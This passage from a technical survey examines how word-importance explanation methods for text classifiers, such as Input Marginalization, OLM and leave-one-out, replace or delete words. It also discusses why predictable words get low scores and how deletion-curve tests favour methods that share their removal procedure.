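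Pham and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2022, measured how often this happens. They hid one word at a time in the texts of three datasets and checked whether BERT's most probable token was the original. They also repeated the count for words that human annotators had highlighted as important. The last row of this table subtracts the mean probabilities from 1:

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
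|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens per text | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| BERT's top prediction is the original word | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| The same, for highlighted words only | 41% | 43% | 69% |
| Mean probability of the original word when BERT predicts it | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Mean limit on the score of those words | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The rate is higher in longer texts, which give BERT more context. Highlighted words were harder to predict than the average word on SST and e-SNLI but slightly easier on MultiRC, probably because MultiRC's annotators highlighted whole sentences, including the articles and prepositions.

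Pham and colleagues use the value of 0.81 from e-SNLI to conclude that a word's score has an empirical upper bound of 0.19. But 0.19 is an average over the words that BERT predicted correctly, and some of those words have a much lower limit and others a higher one. When BERT prefers another token, the original word has a probability below 0.5, so its score can exceed 0.5. The average limit over all words must lie between 0.34 and 0.60 on SST, and between 0.27 and 0.45 on MultiRC.

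For some words the limit is very low. One of their examples is a positive review that calls the film small and then adds, "but it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher." BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 when "stone" is in the context, and "stone" a probability of 0.976 when "stepping" is, so neither word can score more than about 0.02. Kim and colleagues had used the same review to illustrate a strength of IM, which they thought correctly showed the role of "but" in BERT's prediction.

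The other example is a pair of sentences from e-SNLI: "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and "A group of people prepare cars for racing." The correct label is "contradiction", and the balloons are an important reason for it. BERT assigns probabilities of 0.9997 to "hot", 0.988 to "air" and 0.963 to "balloons", so the sum of their scores cannot exceed 0.05, even for a classifier that bases its prediction entirely on these words. Pham and colleagues report that when they randomized part of the classifier, the scores of such words also stayed near zero.

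Better language models would not remove this limit. Pham and colleagues point out that even a perfect masked model would give predictable words a high probability, so those words would still get low scores.

### The limit on the log-odds scale

The limit of 1 − p applies to differences in probability, which OLM uses. IM uses log-odds, and there the result is quite different. Consider a made-up example in which the classifier's output is 0.99, the masked model gives the original word a probability of 0.81, and the output would be 0.10 with any other word. The average for the gap is

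0.81 × 0.99 + 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.82.

The probability differs by 0.17, just below the limit of 0.19. In log-odds, the output falls from 6.63 to 2.20 bits, so the IM score is about 4.4 bits. This is high compared with the scores that Pham and colleagues print for individual words.

IM has a limit too, but it depends on the classifier as well as the masked model. The lowest possible average is p · f(x), which occurs if every other candidate brings the output down to 0. Inserting this value into the IM formula gives

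highest possible score = log₂(1 + (1 − p) / (p · (1 − f(x)))).

The limit depends mainly on the ratio of 1 − p to 1 − f(x), that is, on how far the masked model and the classifier each are from certainty. For a few values, it is as follows:

| Probability of the original word | Output 0.9 | Output 0.99 | Output 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1.7 bits | 4.6 bits | 11.2 bits |
| 0.98 | 0.3 bits | 1.6 bits | 7.7 bits |
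| 0.9997 | 0.004 bits | 0.04 bits | 2.0 bits |

A predictable word must score near zero if the classifier is only moderately confident, but even a predictable word like "stepping" can score high if the classifier is almost certain. *Double Trouble* states that IM always gives highly predictable words a score near zero, which is therefore too strong a claim for the log-odds version it tests.

IM and OLM scores can differ greatly, as in one review for which Pham and colleagues print individual scores. Their classifier labelled "among the year's most intriguing explorations of alienation" positive with a probability of 0.9996. The word "of" has an IM score of 1.54 bits, which corresponds to a fall in probability of only about 0.0008. Replacing "intriguing", which has the highest score at 5.03 bits, lowers the average probability by only about 0.013. On OLM's scale, all the words in this review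 would score close to zero.

Pham and colleagues define attributions as numbers from −1 to 1, and give the same range for their table of average scores. But their formula for IM is a difference of log-odds, and the individual scores they print go up to 11.7. They do not describe rescaling the scores, and neither do Kim and colleagues. If Pham and colleagues divided all the scores in a text by the largest absolute score, the limit of 0.19 would not apply to the results, because at least one word would always score 1 or −1.

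The average sizes of IM scores only partly fit the explanation that predictable words lower the scores. They were 0.17 on SST, 0.15 on e-SNLI and 0.02 on MultiRC, compared with 0.22, 0.15 and 0.09 for deletion. IM's average is much smaller than deletion's on MultiRC, where BERT predicts the most words correctly. But the two averages are equal on e-SNLI, even though BERT predicts more words correctly there than on SST, where IM's average is lower. The predictability of the original word is therefore only one of several influences on the size of the scores.

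### Information added or reliance

Whether a low score for a predictable word is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Harbecke interprets a word's OLM score as the information the word adds to the rest of the text, and considers that information negligible when the masked model predicts the word with very high probability. If a reader can fill in "hot" from "air balloons for takeoff", the word adds almost no information, so under this interpretation its score should be near zero.

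Pham and colleagues ask which words the classifier's decision depends on. The classifier receives only tokens, not BERT's probabilities, and it may have learned to rely on "hot" even though "air" and "balloons" would have served equally well. If so, changing "hot" to another word would change the prediction, but someone checking the classifier for faults would not learn this from an explanation that gives "hot" a score near zero.

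Two hypothetical classifiers give the balloon text the same label, but one relies entirely on "hot" and the other entirely on "balloons". The OLM score of "hot" is at most 0.0003 for the first classifier and exactly 0 for the second. With 100 random draws, both scores would almost certainly come out as 0, so they would not show which classifier relies on "hot".

Harbecke and Alt hold that we should examine a classifier only on texts that could actually occur, so they could reply that the difference between the two classifiers has little practical effect. If "hot" nearly always precedes "air balloons", the two classifiers behave alike on almost all real texts of this kind. This reply is reasonable if we want to know how a classifier behaves on ordinary text, but less convincing if we want to know how it will behave when the text changes, for example when it comes from another source or an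 author deliberately rewords it.

Even on Harbecke's reading, a phrase can have a high score when each of its words has a low one, because each word is scored with the rest of the phrase still in place. "Hot" adds little to "air balloons", and "balloons" adds little to "hot air", but "hot air balloons" adds a great deal to "A group of people prepare". A coloured display of word scores makes it easy to conclude wrongly from three low scores that the balloons did not matter.

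OLM and IM thus measure the information a word adds, to the extent that BERT's probabilities match those of real texts. Sampling error aside, a nonzero score also proves that the classifier's output depends on the word, because a word the classifier ignored would score exactly zero. But a score near zero does not show that the classifier ignores the word.

### Leaving out the original word

One fix is to average only over the other candidates. The score then becomes f(x) − m, which is the original OLM score divided by 1 − p, so the limit of 1 − p no longer applies. A word that the classifier ignores still scores zero, and OLM's four axioms still hold.

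Pham and colleagues advise against this repair. They argue that when BERT is nearly certain of the original word, the other tokens have a combined probability of practically zero, so using them would produce the kind of unnatural text that IM was meant to avoid.

Their own examples only partly support this objection. The leading alternative to "stepping" is "rolling", and "a good rolling stone for director Sprecher" makes little sense. But one of the alternatives to "stone" is "point", which gives the natural phrase "a good stepping point". For "balloons", BERT's second choice is "balloon", which has about three quarters of the remaining probability. It is plausible but means almost the same thing, so the score could stay low even without the original word. For words that BERT predicts correctly, the other candidates have 14% to 19% of the probability on average, so plausible replacements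 are possible.

Leaving out the original word creates a different problem, because errors in BERT's probabilities for unlikely words then matter far more. In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", the full average gave the comma a score of about 0.001. If we leave out the comma and use only the other two candidates that Kim and colleagues print, "a" and "not", the average output is 0.88 and the score rises to 0.097, slightly more than the 0.089 from [PAD] that they considered misleadingly high. The candidates they do not print have about as much probability as "a" and "not" together, so the actual score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.54. These unprinted candidates hardly affect the full average, but they account for half of the result once the comma is left out.

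The repaired score also measures something different, which is how the classifier's output would change if the text contained some other word in this position. It still depends on the masked model, which sets the weight of each alternative. One could report both 1 − p and f(x) − m instead of choosing between the two versions, which would show whether a low score comes from a predictable word or from a classifier that responds similarly to the alternatives. BERT's list of probabilities already contains p, and the classifier has already processed the candidates, so IM would need no additional runs. OLM would need more draws wherever nearly all of its 100 replacements are the original word.

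## Whether unnatural inputs mislead the explanation

In both 2020 papers, the case for likely replacements is that classifiers respond oddly to unnatural text, so deletion and placeholder tokens give misleading scores. Later work has questioned both this argument and the size of the effect. Some researchers propose training the classifier on texts with missing words instead.

### Two arguments for likely replacements

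Kim and colleagues start from a finding by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) that neural networks tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs. If a placeholder token makes a text out-of-distribution, the classifier's confidence drops no matter which word the placeholder replaces. Leave-one-out includes this drop in the word's score, so even a comma can seem important. If the drop were the same at every position, the ranking of the words would not change, but words that don't matter would still get substantial scores.

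As evidence, they use the sentiment ratings that human annotators gave to single words in SST-2. Over 500 explanations, words rated neutral had an average score of 0.053 with IM and 0.175 with [PAD]. This fits the argument, but the difference could have another cause. Many neutral words are articles, prepositions or punctuation marks, which BERT predicts easily, and this lowers their IM scores even if [PAD] causes no distortion.

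Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Suppose it gives "It's a masterpiece." a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and gives any ungrammatical text 0.05. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a.", and deleting "a" leaves "It's masterpiece.", so both words score 0.90. Deleting "failure" or "a" from the negative review "It's a failure." changes neither the label nor its probability, so both words score 0. Neither set of scores shows which word carries the sentiment. Replacing "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure" keeps the sentence grammatical, so the output depends on the meaning of the new word.

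In this example, unnatural text can make a score too low or too high, whereas Kim and colleagues' argument implies only inflated scores. Harbecke and Alt do not claim to have found a classifier that behaves this way. They acknowledge that a language model sometimes produces ungrammatical text, or grammatical text that makes no sense for the task.

### What the classifier learned and what it did not

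Hase and colleagues agree that unnatural inputs are a problem, but they reject the usual reason, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues (2019). On that account, we can't tell whether the output fell because the text lost information or because the new text was out-of-distribution. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained classifier, the change in the text unambiguously caused the change in output. Training on texts with [MASK] would have produced a different classifier.

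This reply also applies to Harbecke and Alt's imagined classifier, which treats bad grammar as a sign of a negative review. The high deletion score of "a" correctly reflects this. Someone checking the classifier for faults would want to know about it, and OLM would mostly hide it by keeping the sentence grammatical. But the deletion scores would not help someone who wants to know which words made this particular review positive.

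Hase and colleagues argue from what people expect of an explanation. They call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it conveys a different kind of information than people think it does. People expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data. But on inputs unlike that data, the classifier's output depends heavily on the random seed, which determines the network's initial values and the order of the training examples. It also depends on the model's prior, the tendencies its designers built in before training.

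Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing the only word with [MASK] always produces the same input, so every word's score is f(word) − f([MASK]). The dictionary doesn't contain [MASK], so nothing in the training data determines the second term. Suppose we train the classifier twice with different seeds, and both versions give "superb" a probability of 0.9 for "positive" and "decent" 0.6:

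| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Output for [MASK] | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score of "superb" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score of "decent" | 0.3 | −0.2 |

"Decent" counts in favour of "positive" with one seed and against it with the other, even though both classifiers learned the same thing about the word. The ranking stays the same here because every score shifts by the same amount. In longer texts, the output for [MASK] can vary with its position and context, so the ranking may change too.

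Hase and colleagues note that neural networks trained with different random seeds vary even on natural inputs such as ordinary test data, although the training data at least constrains their outputs there. A direct test of their argument would compare how much the scores of individual words vary between seeds for each kind of replacement. Their experiments mainly measure accuracy and do not make this comparison.

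The dictionary example also shows that likely text is not always close to the classifier's training data. With no context around the gap, BERT might predict a full stop. A sentiment dictionary doesn't contain full stops, so the classifier's output for one could be as arbitrary as its output for [MASK].

### Conditional and unconditional replacement

IM and OLM use conditional replacement, which chooses replacements according to the words around the gap. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) used unconditional replacement, which relies on the overall frequency of each value and ignores the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues considered this a poor approximation, but Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020) that it is the right way to drop an input when explaining a model.

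Their argument uses a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality between observing a value and setting it. Wet pavement is evidence of rain, but wetting the pavement with a hose does not make it rain. When we run a model on inputs we choose, we are setting those inputs. Setting one does not affect the others, so the inputs we keep should not influence how we replace the ones we drop.

Bucur (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The model computes Y = βX₂ and ignores X₁. Both inputs are 0 on average, but they are related. When X₁ has the value x₁, the average of X₂ is αx₁.

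The example uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit. We start with all inputs unknown and reveal them one at a time, crediting each input with the change it makes to the model's average output. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

With conditional averages, revealing X₁ first changes the average output from 0 to βαx₁, because X₂ averages αx₁ when X₁ = x₁. Revealing X₁ second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is ½βαx₁, even though the model doesn't use X₁. With unconditional averages, revealing X₁ never changes the average output, so X₁ gets 0 and X₂ gets the full βx₂.

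IM and OLM do not compute Shapley values. They start with the complete text and remove one word. The same two-input model shows what this changes. If α and β are both 1 and both inputs have the value 2, the scores are as follows:

| Method | X₁ (ignored) | X₂ (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, unconditional | 0 | 2 |
| Removing one input, conditional | 0 | 0 |
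| Removing one input, unconditional | 0 | 2 |

IM and OLM work like the third row, where the score of X₂ is β(x₂ − αx₁). X₂ gets credit only for the part of its value that X₁ does not predict. Because X₁ predicts it perfectly, X₂ gets no credit, even though it is the only input the model uses. For the same reason, "hot" scores near zero in "hot air balloons", even for a classifier that relies on it. IM and OLM do not share the error of the conditional Shapley values, which give credit to an input the model ignores.

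The advantage of unconditional replacement is less clear for text. The formula Y = βX₂ works for any combination of inputs, but a classifier learns only from natural texts. Unconditional replacement would often turn "a good stepping stone" into something like "a good the stone". The classifier still returns a probability for this phrase, but its training data did little to determine that probability, so Hase and colleagues' argument applies. Conditional replacement avoids much of this unnatural text but gives low scores to predictable words. With unconditional replacement, the scores no longer depend on BERT's predictions, but they do depend on the classifier's outputs for unnatural text.

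The disagreement extends beyond text classifiers. SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values, originally used unconditional averages only as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues think this encouraged other researchers to "improve" SHAP in the wrong direction, toward conditional averages. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also criticizes conditional averages, but for when scientists study a model's inputs to learn about the world. Even with just two features, considering one only in the observed context of the other can create false associations. The proposed correction requires knowing what causes what in the data, which would be hard to determine for the words of a film review.

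### Does IM estimate a treatment effect?

Pham and colleagues also use Pearl's framework, but they treat conditional replacement as the best available choice. They want to estimate the individual treatment effect, which here is the effect of a word on the classifier's output for one particular text:

f(x) − E[f(x) | do(T = 0)].

T = 0 means that we "realistically remove" the word, and "do" means that we remove it ourselves rather than observe a text without it. They describe leave-one-out as a biased estimate of this effect because it relies on a single unrealistic text. They consider IM the closest estimate and set the second term equal to the average over BERT's predictions.

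In medicine, researchers have to estimate treatment effects because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a classifier, we can run the text with any replacement and get the exact output, but we still have to choose how much weight to give each replacement. The formula doesn't determine these weights, because "realistically remove" doesn't specify a replacement.

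If realistic removal means drawing a word from BERT's predictions, the full IM average equals the second term by definition. If removal means deletion, leave-one-out is exact and IM is biased. Calling either method biased therefore requires an independent definition of the correct replacement. BERT's probabilities don't provide one, because they describe which words people tend to write in a given context. Janzing and colleagues warn against confusing this kind of observational information with the result of an intervention.

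IM therefore measures the effect of one intervention, replacing the word with BERT's predictions. This effect may be useful to measure, but the causal notation is no reason to prefer this intervention to others.

### A comparison of five removal methods

Hase and colleagues tested how strongly classifiers react to different ways of removing tokens. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, using 10,000 training examples from each dataset and ten random seeds for each combination. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from each validation text and measured how far accuracy fell. They compared five methods:

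- editing the attention mask so that the network skips the removed tokens
- marginalization, using replacements from BERT, or from RoBERTa when the classifier was a RoBERTa model
- replacing the tokens with [MASK]
- deletion
- replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros.

The idea is that if two methods remove the same tokens but one leads to lower accuracy, its texts are further from the training distribution. Editing the attention mask and inserting [MASK] did best. The better of these two led the third-best method by the following margins at most:

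| | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

All four differences were statistically significant. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on SST-2, and marginalization was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the attention mask or [MASK] for classifiers with ordinary training.

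The result for marginalization is hard to interpret because the methods were not compared equally. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. For marginalization, they used only one set because of the computation required. With 50% of the tokens removed, a given token has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of being missing from all ten versions, and with 80% removed, the chance is still only about 11%. The ten predictions together drew on nearly the whole text, while marginalization used a single version with much of the text missing. This difference could account for much of the 10-point gap.

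Accuracy is also an uncertain measure of how natural the texts are. If BERT replaces "great" with "terrible", the new sentence may be natural and still lead to the wrong label. In theory, averaging over replacements should correct for this, because the full average would be the best possible prediction from the remaining words if the masked model's probabilities and the classifier's were both exactly right. Low accuracy may therefore come from errors in the replacements or too few samples, as well as from out-of-distribution text.

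Hase and colleagues drew ten samples for each average, which gave slightly better accuracy on SNLI than 25, 50 or 100. Even with only ten samples, marginalization was more than ten times slower than the other methods. The experiment took close to 48 hours with marginalization and at most 12 hours with each of the others, even though the others processed ten versions of every text.

The good result for [MASK], which Kim and colleagues had left out of their comparison, is perhaps more informative. Fine-tuning may not completely erase what BERT and RoBERTa learned about [MASK] in pretraining. But the experiment removed many tokens at once, whereas IM and OLM normally replace only one.

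### Accuracy lost when one word is missing

Pham and colleagues measured the effect of removing a single word, using BERT classifiers and whole validation sets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost:

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original texts | 87.83% | 90.92% | 69.10% |
| Loss when one word is deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
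| Loss when BERT replaces one word | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |

Deleting a word lowered the classifier's performance by at most 5 points, and replacing the word instead reduced that drop by at most 1.32 points. Pham and colleagues conclude that deleting one word does not make a text unnatural enough to harm the classifier much, and they question whether realistic replacements are needed when only one word is removed.

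The figures are strong evidence that real sentiment classifiers don't resemble the one Harbecke and Alt imagined. That classifier would label most positive reviews negative after a deletion, because most deletions leave an ungrammatical sentence. If about half the reviews are positive, its accuracy would fall by tens of points, but the observed drop was 3.52 points. The classifiers Harbecke and Alt explained might still be more sensitive to grammar than Pham and colleagues'. On the grammar dataset CoLA, a deletion can change the correct label itself.

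Kim and colleagues' argument is harder to test this way because they claim that odd inputs lower the classifier's confidence, and accuracy changes only when the label does. In their film review, replacing the comma with [PAD] gave it a score of 2.5 bits but did not change the label, so this review would not add to the loss of accuracy. Accuracy can therefore fall only slightly even when the scores are heavily distorted, especially scores in log-odds.

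The advantage of BERT's replacements may also be smaller than it looks, because BERT often puts the original word back. If Pham and colleagues sampled replacements according to BERT's probabilities, between 34% and 60% of the SST texts would have changed. Accuracy can fall only on those texts, so the loss among them would be between 3.7 and 6.5 points, which is more than the loss from deletion. This larger loss would not mean that the replacements were less natural, because BERT can insert a word with the opposite meaning, and a different label may then be correct.

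### Training the classifier on texts with missing words

We can add texts with missing words to the training data instead of looking for a replacement that resembles that data. Hase and colleagues do this with a method they call counterfactual training. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Removing the tokens that an explanation method selects would be closer to how researchers later use the classifier, but generating explanations throughout training would take too much computation.

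This training reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. In tests with BERT on SNLI, the training made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared, although with 80% of the tokens removed, the attention mask was still 2.23 points better than zero vectors. Marginalization required too much computation for Hase and colleagues to train classifiers with it. For classifiers with counterfactual training, they recommend the attention mask, [MASK] or deletion.

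A classifier with this training may learn to compute something close to the average in IM by itself. Each copy keeps its original label, so the best prediction for a text with a gap is the probability of each label given the remaining words:

p(label | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · p(label | x₋ᵢ, w).

This is the IM formula with the true probabilities in place of BERT's and the classifier's predictions. The classifier learns these probabilities from the task's own data, such as film reviews, and needs no separate masked model. But this is still conditional replacement, so predictable words can score near zero. If the classifier learns to infer "hot" from "air balloons", masking "hot" will hardly change its output. The low score correctly describes how the classifier responds to a missing word, but not how it would respond to "cold air balloons".

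Unlike IM and OLM, the method also produces a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use that we can't retrain.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this kind of training to any amount of missing text. They left half of each batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they replaced a random percentage of the tokens, between 0 and 100, with [MASK]. They tested the method with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Some runs with the larger RoBERTa failed to train properly on two artificial datasets.

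The first test on masked texts replaced every token with [MASK]. This leaves only the text's length as a clue, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always choosing the most common label. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this, while those with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level. BERT and RoBERTa's original training with [MASK] may therefore help with moderate amounts of masking, but it is not enough for a text made up entirely of masks.

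They also used a statistical test that compares the values inside the network for a masked text with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only classifiers with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, including when an explanation method chose which tokens to mask. The test can only provide evidence that a text is out-of-distribution, so passing does not prove that the text is in-distribution. The test also flagged some completely masked texts on which the classifier performed well, probably because few of the validation texts were completely masked.

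Madsen and colleagues then masked the tokens that each of several explanation methods ranked highest and measured how much faster performance fell than with random masking. On SST-2, leave-one-out with [MASK] scored 51.6, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients, which is based on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the tokens' vectors. Only a search for the most damaging order of masking did better, at 56.4. The measure somewhat favours leave-one-out because both use [MASK]. Madsen and colleagues did not measure the methods' faithfulness without masked fine-tuning because they consider the measure invalid for ordinary classifiers. The claim that masked fine-tuning makes leave-one-out more faithful therefore rests mainly on the argument that the masked texts are no longer out-of-distribution.

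The company Guide Labs has since applied the idea to a much larger model that generates text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns by reconstructing texts in which [MASK] has replaced anywhere from none to all of the tokens, so its original training already covers missing words and it needs no special fine-tuning for this purpose. An input token's score is

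score of token i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with [MASK] at position i),

where ℓ is the logit of a generated token, the number that the model computes for it before converting all such numbers into probabilities. The developers call [MASK] a "trained absence baseline" because the model has learned what to predict when a token is missing. They require every change used in an explanation to be of a kind that the model met in training, which rules out zero vectors and random tokens. Masking one token meets this requirement by design, but that alone does not prevent a predictable token from scoring near zero, because the model also learns to infer missing tokens from their context.

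## Tests that delete or replace the highlighted words

Nobody can look up which words a classifier relied on, so researchers test explanations indirectly. If an explanation ranks the right words first, removing those words should quickly lower the classifier's confidence in its label. A deletion curve measures this in four steps:

1. Sort the tokens of a text from the highest score to the lowest.
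2. Remove the first token, run the classifier, and record its probability for the label it originally chose.
3. Remove the second token as well, run the classifier again, and continue down the list.
4. Plot the probabilities against the share of tokens removed and take the area under the curve.

A smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose a classifier gives a review's label a probability of 0.95, and two explanations pick the same four words in different orders. With the first order, the probability falls to 0.60, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. With the second, it falls to 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. The average height over these four points is 0.41 for the first curve and 0.64 for the second, although both end at 0.30.

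This test depends only on the order of the tokens, not the size of their scores. IM and OLM both give the highest score to the token whose replacements give the lowest average output, but IM converts probabilities to log-odds before subtracting and OLM does not. If both used the full sum, they would produce identical curves, even though scores in bits differ greatly in size from scores in probabilities.

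### Filling the gaps from BERT

Kim and colleagues took the deletion curve from image classification, where researchers had set pixels to zero in order of importance. They argued that deleting words or replacing them with [PAD] would again create out-of-distribution text, so their version replaces each token with one drawn from BERT's predictions. The curve stops after 20% of the tokens have been replaced (four in a 20-token text), because BERT learned to make predictions with only part of a text hidden and may do worse when too many tokens have changed.

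On 700 SST-2 sentences, IM did best with an average area of 0.4972 (lower is better), compared with 0.5170 for leave-one-out with [UNK] and 0.5284 for leave-one-out with [PAD]. The comparison did not include plain deletion or replacement with [MASK], a token that does not appear in a classifier's training.

They also compared the scores with human annotators' sentiment tags for single words. In 100 sentences, they measured the share of positive-tagged words that were among the ten highest-scoring tokens. This share averaged 0.72 for IM and 0.64 for [PAD]. But ten tokens are half of an average SST-2 text, so choosing ten at random would find about half of its positive words. In a sentence of ten tokens or fewer, every method gets a perfect result. The test also assumes that the classifier relies on the words people consider positive, so it measures plausibility (agreement with people's judgment)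 more directly than faithfulness (agreement with what the classifier relied on).

IM gave neutral words an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for [PAD], but this doesn't show that its scores are accurate either. Many neutral words are easy to predict, so a method that ignored the classifier and scored each word by how badly BERT predicts it would also give low scores to many commas and articles. A method that scored every word 0 would get the best possible result.

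### The same comparison with plain deletion

Pham and colleagues suspected that the BERT-filled curve favours IM because both use BERT to replace words. They repeated the comparison with plain deletion as a fourth explainer, and measured each explainer with two curves, one that deletes the words and one that replaces them with BERT's predictions. Both curves stop at 20% of the tokens. They also repeated the SST-2 experiment with replacements from RoBERTa. These are the areas, where lower is better:

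| Data and masked model | How the test removes words | IM | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | Deletes them | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | **0.4241** |
| SST-2, BERT | Replaces them | **0.4922** | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Deletes them | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | **0.2506** |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Replaces them | **0.2816** | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
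| SST-2, RoBERTa | Deletes them | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | **0.4416** |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Replaces them | **0.4798** | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |

IM is the best explainer in all three rows where the masked language model fills the gaps. In all three rows where the test deletes words, deletion is the best and IM is the worst.

Pham and colleagues describe their reproduction of the 2020 result as successful, and IM again ranked first. But its lead over [PAD] on SST-2 shrank from 0.031 to 0.005, and [PAD] and [UNK] swapped ranks. Part of the change comes from their shortcut of averaging over BERT's top 10 candidates. With the original threshold, IM's area was 0.4824, which restores about half of the lead. Changing the number of candidates therefore affected IM's area more than switching between IM and [PAD] did in the main comparison.

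IM trails deletion by more when the test deletes words than it leads by when the test replaces them. On e-SNLI, for example, the gaps are 0.141 and 0.051. This does not show that deletion is the better explainer, because the two tests produce curves with different scales. When BERT restores an original word in the replacement test, the output does not drop at that step for any explainer, so the areas under the curves may be closer together.

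The [PAD] and [UNK] explainers offer a more informative comparison with IM, because neither test removes words the way they do. Both beat IM when the test deletes words, so IM's last place can't be due only to the deletion explainer being tested with its own removal method. But [PAD], [UNK] and deletion all remove a word without putting another in its place, while IM substitutes predicted words. The [PAD] and [UNK] explainers may therefore have a smaller version of deletion's advantage.

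### Why sharing a removal method helps

Leave-one-out by deletion gives the highest score to the word whose deletion leaves the lowest output. The first step of a deletion curve deletes the word an explainer scores highest and records the output, so by definition no other explainer can get a lower first point.

The same is true of IM when the test draws its replacements from BERT. When the test replaces a word, the classifier's expected output is the average that IM calculates for that position. IM ranks the word with the lowest average first, so no explainer can beat it at the first step, on average over many draws. This would be true for any classifier and any masked language model, even one that proposed absurd words.

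That guarantee doesn't hold after the first step, because the explainers score each word by removing it from the complete text, while the test removes it from a text that has already lost other words. The 20% limit makes the first step more important. In a text of 20 tokens, that step is one of four removals, compared with one of 20 if the test removed every token.

Pham and colleagues' BERT-filled test also helps IM by inserting BERT's most probable token instead of a random draw. On SST, this token is the original word about half of the time. If a classifier bases its prediction for the hot air balloon text entirely on "hot", a correct explanation ranks "hot" first. The test then hides "hot", BERT puts it back, and the output stays the same, which counts against the explanation. IM gives "hot" a low score on the probability scale and is likely to put words that BERT would change at the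 top of its ranking. The test and IM therefore miss the same words, and their agreement does not show that those words are unimportant.

One result seems to contradict this account. *Interpretation of NLP Models with Input Marginalization*, a University of Washington course project by Mehta, Patwardhan and colleagues, reproduced the 2020 comparison on 700 SST-2 sentences and reported areas of 0.4834 for IM, 0.5328 for [UNK] and 0.5608 for [PAD]. Their written formula fills the gaps with [PAD], not BERT's predictions. If their code does the same, IM beat the [PAD] explainer on a test that should favour [PAD]. This is possible, because their formula continues the curve through the whole text and the guarantee covers only the first step. But the formula may not match their code. Mehta and colleagues mention subtle bugs in how they calculated the area and found the original paper's description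 of the test too brief. They also trained each classifier only once. Pham and colleagues' larger comparison, which also tested plain deletion, is better evidence.

A test that changes words the same way an explainer does can show that the explainer ranks words by the effect of that change, and that the ranking holds up when several words change together. But it can't settle the dispute over whether deleting a word or replacing it with BERT's predictions is the better way to measure importance.

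### Insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Three related measures also have to remove words. Insertion starts with an empty text and adds the words back from the highest score down, so a larger area is better. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define them for a text of L words as

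comprehensiveness = average over k of [ f(x) − f(x without the top k words) ]

sufficiency = average over k of [ f(x) − f(the top k words alone) ],

where k runs from 0 to L. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency.

Comprehensiveness equals f(x) minus the average height of the deletion curve. Since f(x) is the same for every explainer, the two measures produce the same ranking of explainers if they cover the same steps. Comprehensiveness also has the same bias.

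For insertion and sufficiency, the bias is weaker than it may seem. Just before the insertion curve reaches the complete text, only the lowest-scoring word is missing. Leave-one-out by deletion gives the lowest score to the word whose deletion leaves the highest output, so no other method can do better at that step. It has no guaranteed advantage when only one or two words are present. Hase and colleagues measured sufficiency on texts that keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of their tokens, so their version doesn't include the step where only one word is missing. Pham and colleagues say that the bias exists "in principle" in all three measures, but their table covers only deletion curves.

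Filling the gaps with BERT would be difficult when measuring sufficiency. If the test keeps only 10% of the words, BERT would have to predict the other 90%, far above the limit that Kim and colleagues set for their curve.

Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out by deletion is optimal on two other tests. One checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label, and the other correlates the scores with the drops in output from single deletions. They then compare explainers over the full range of k, using a RoBERTa classifier and SST sentences with an average of 19 words. The test deletes words without replacement:

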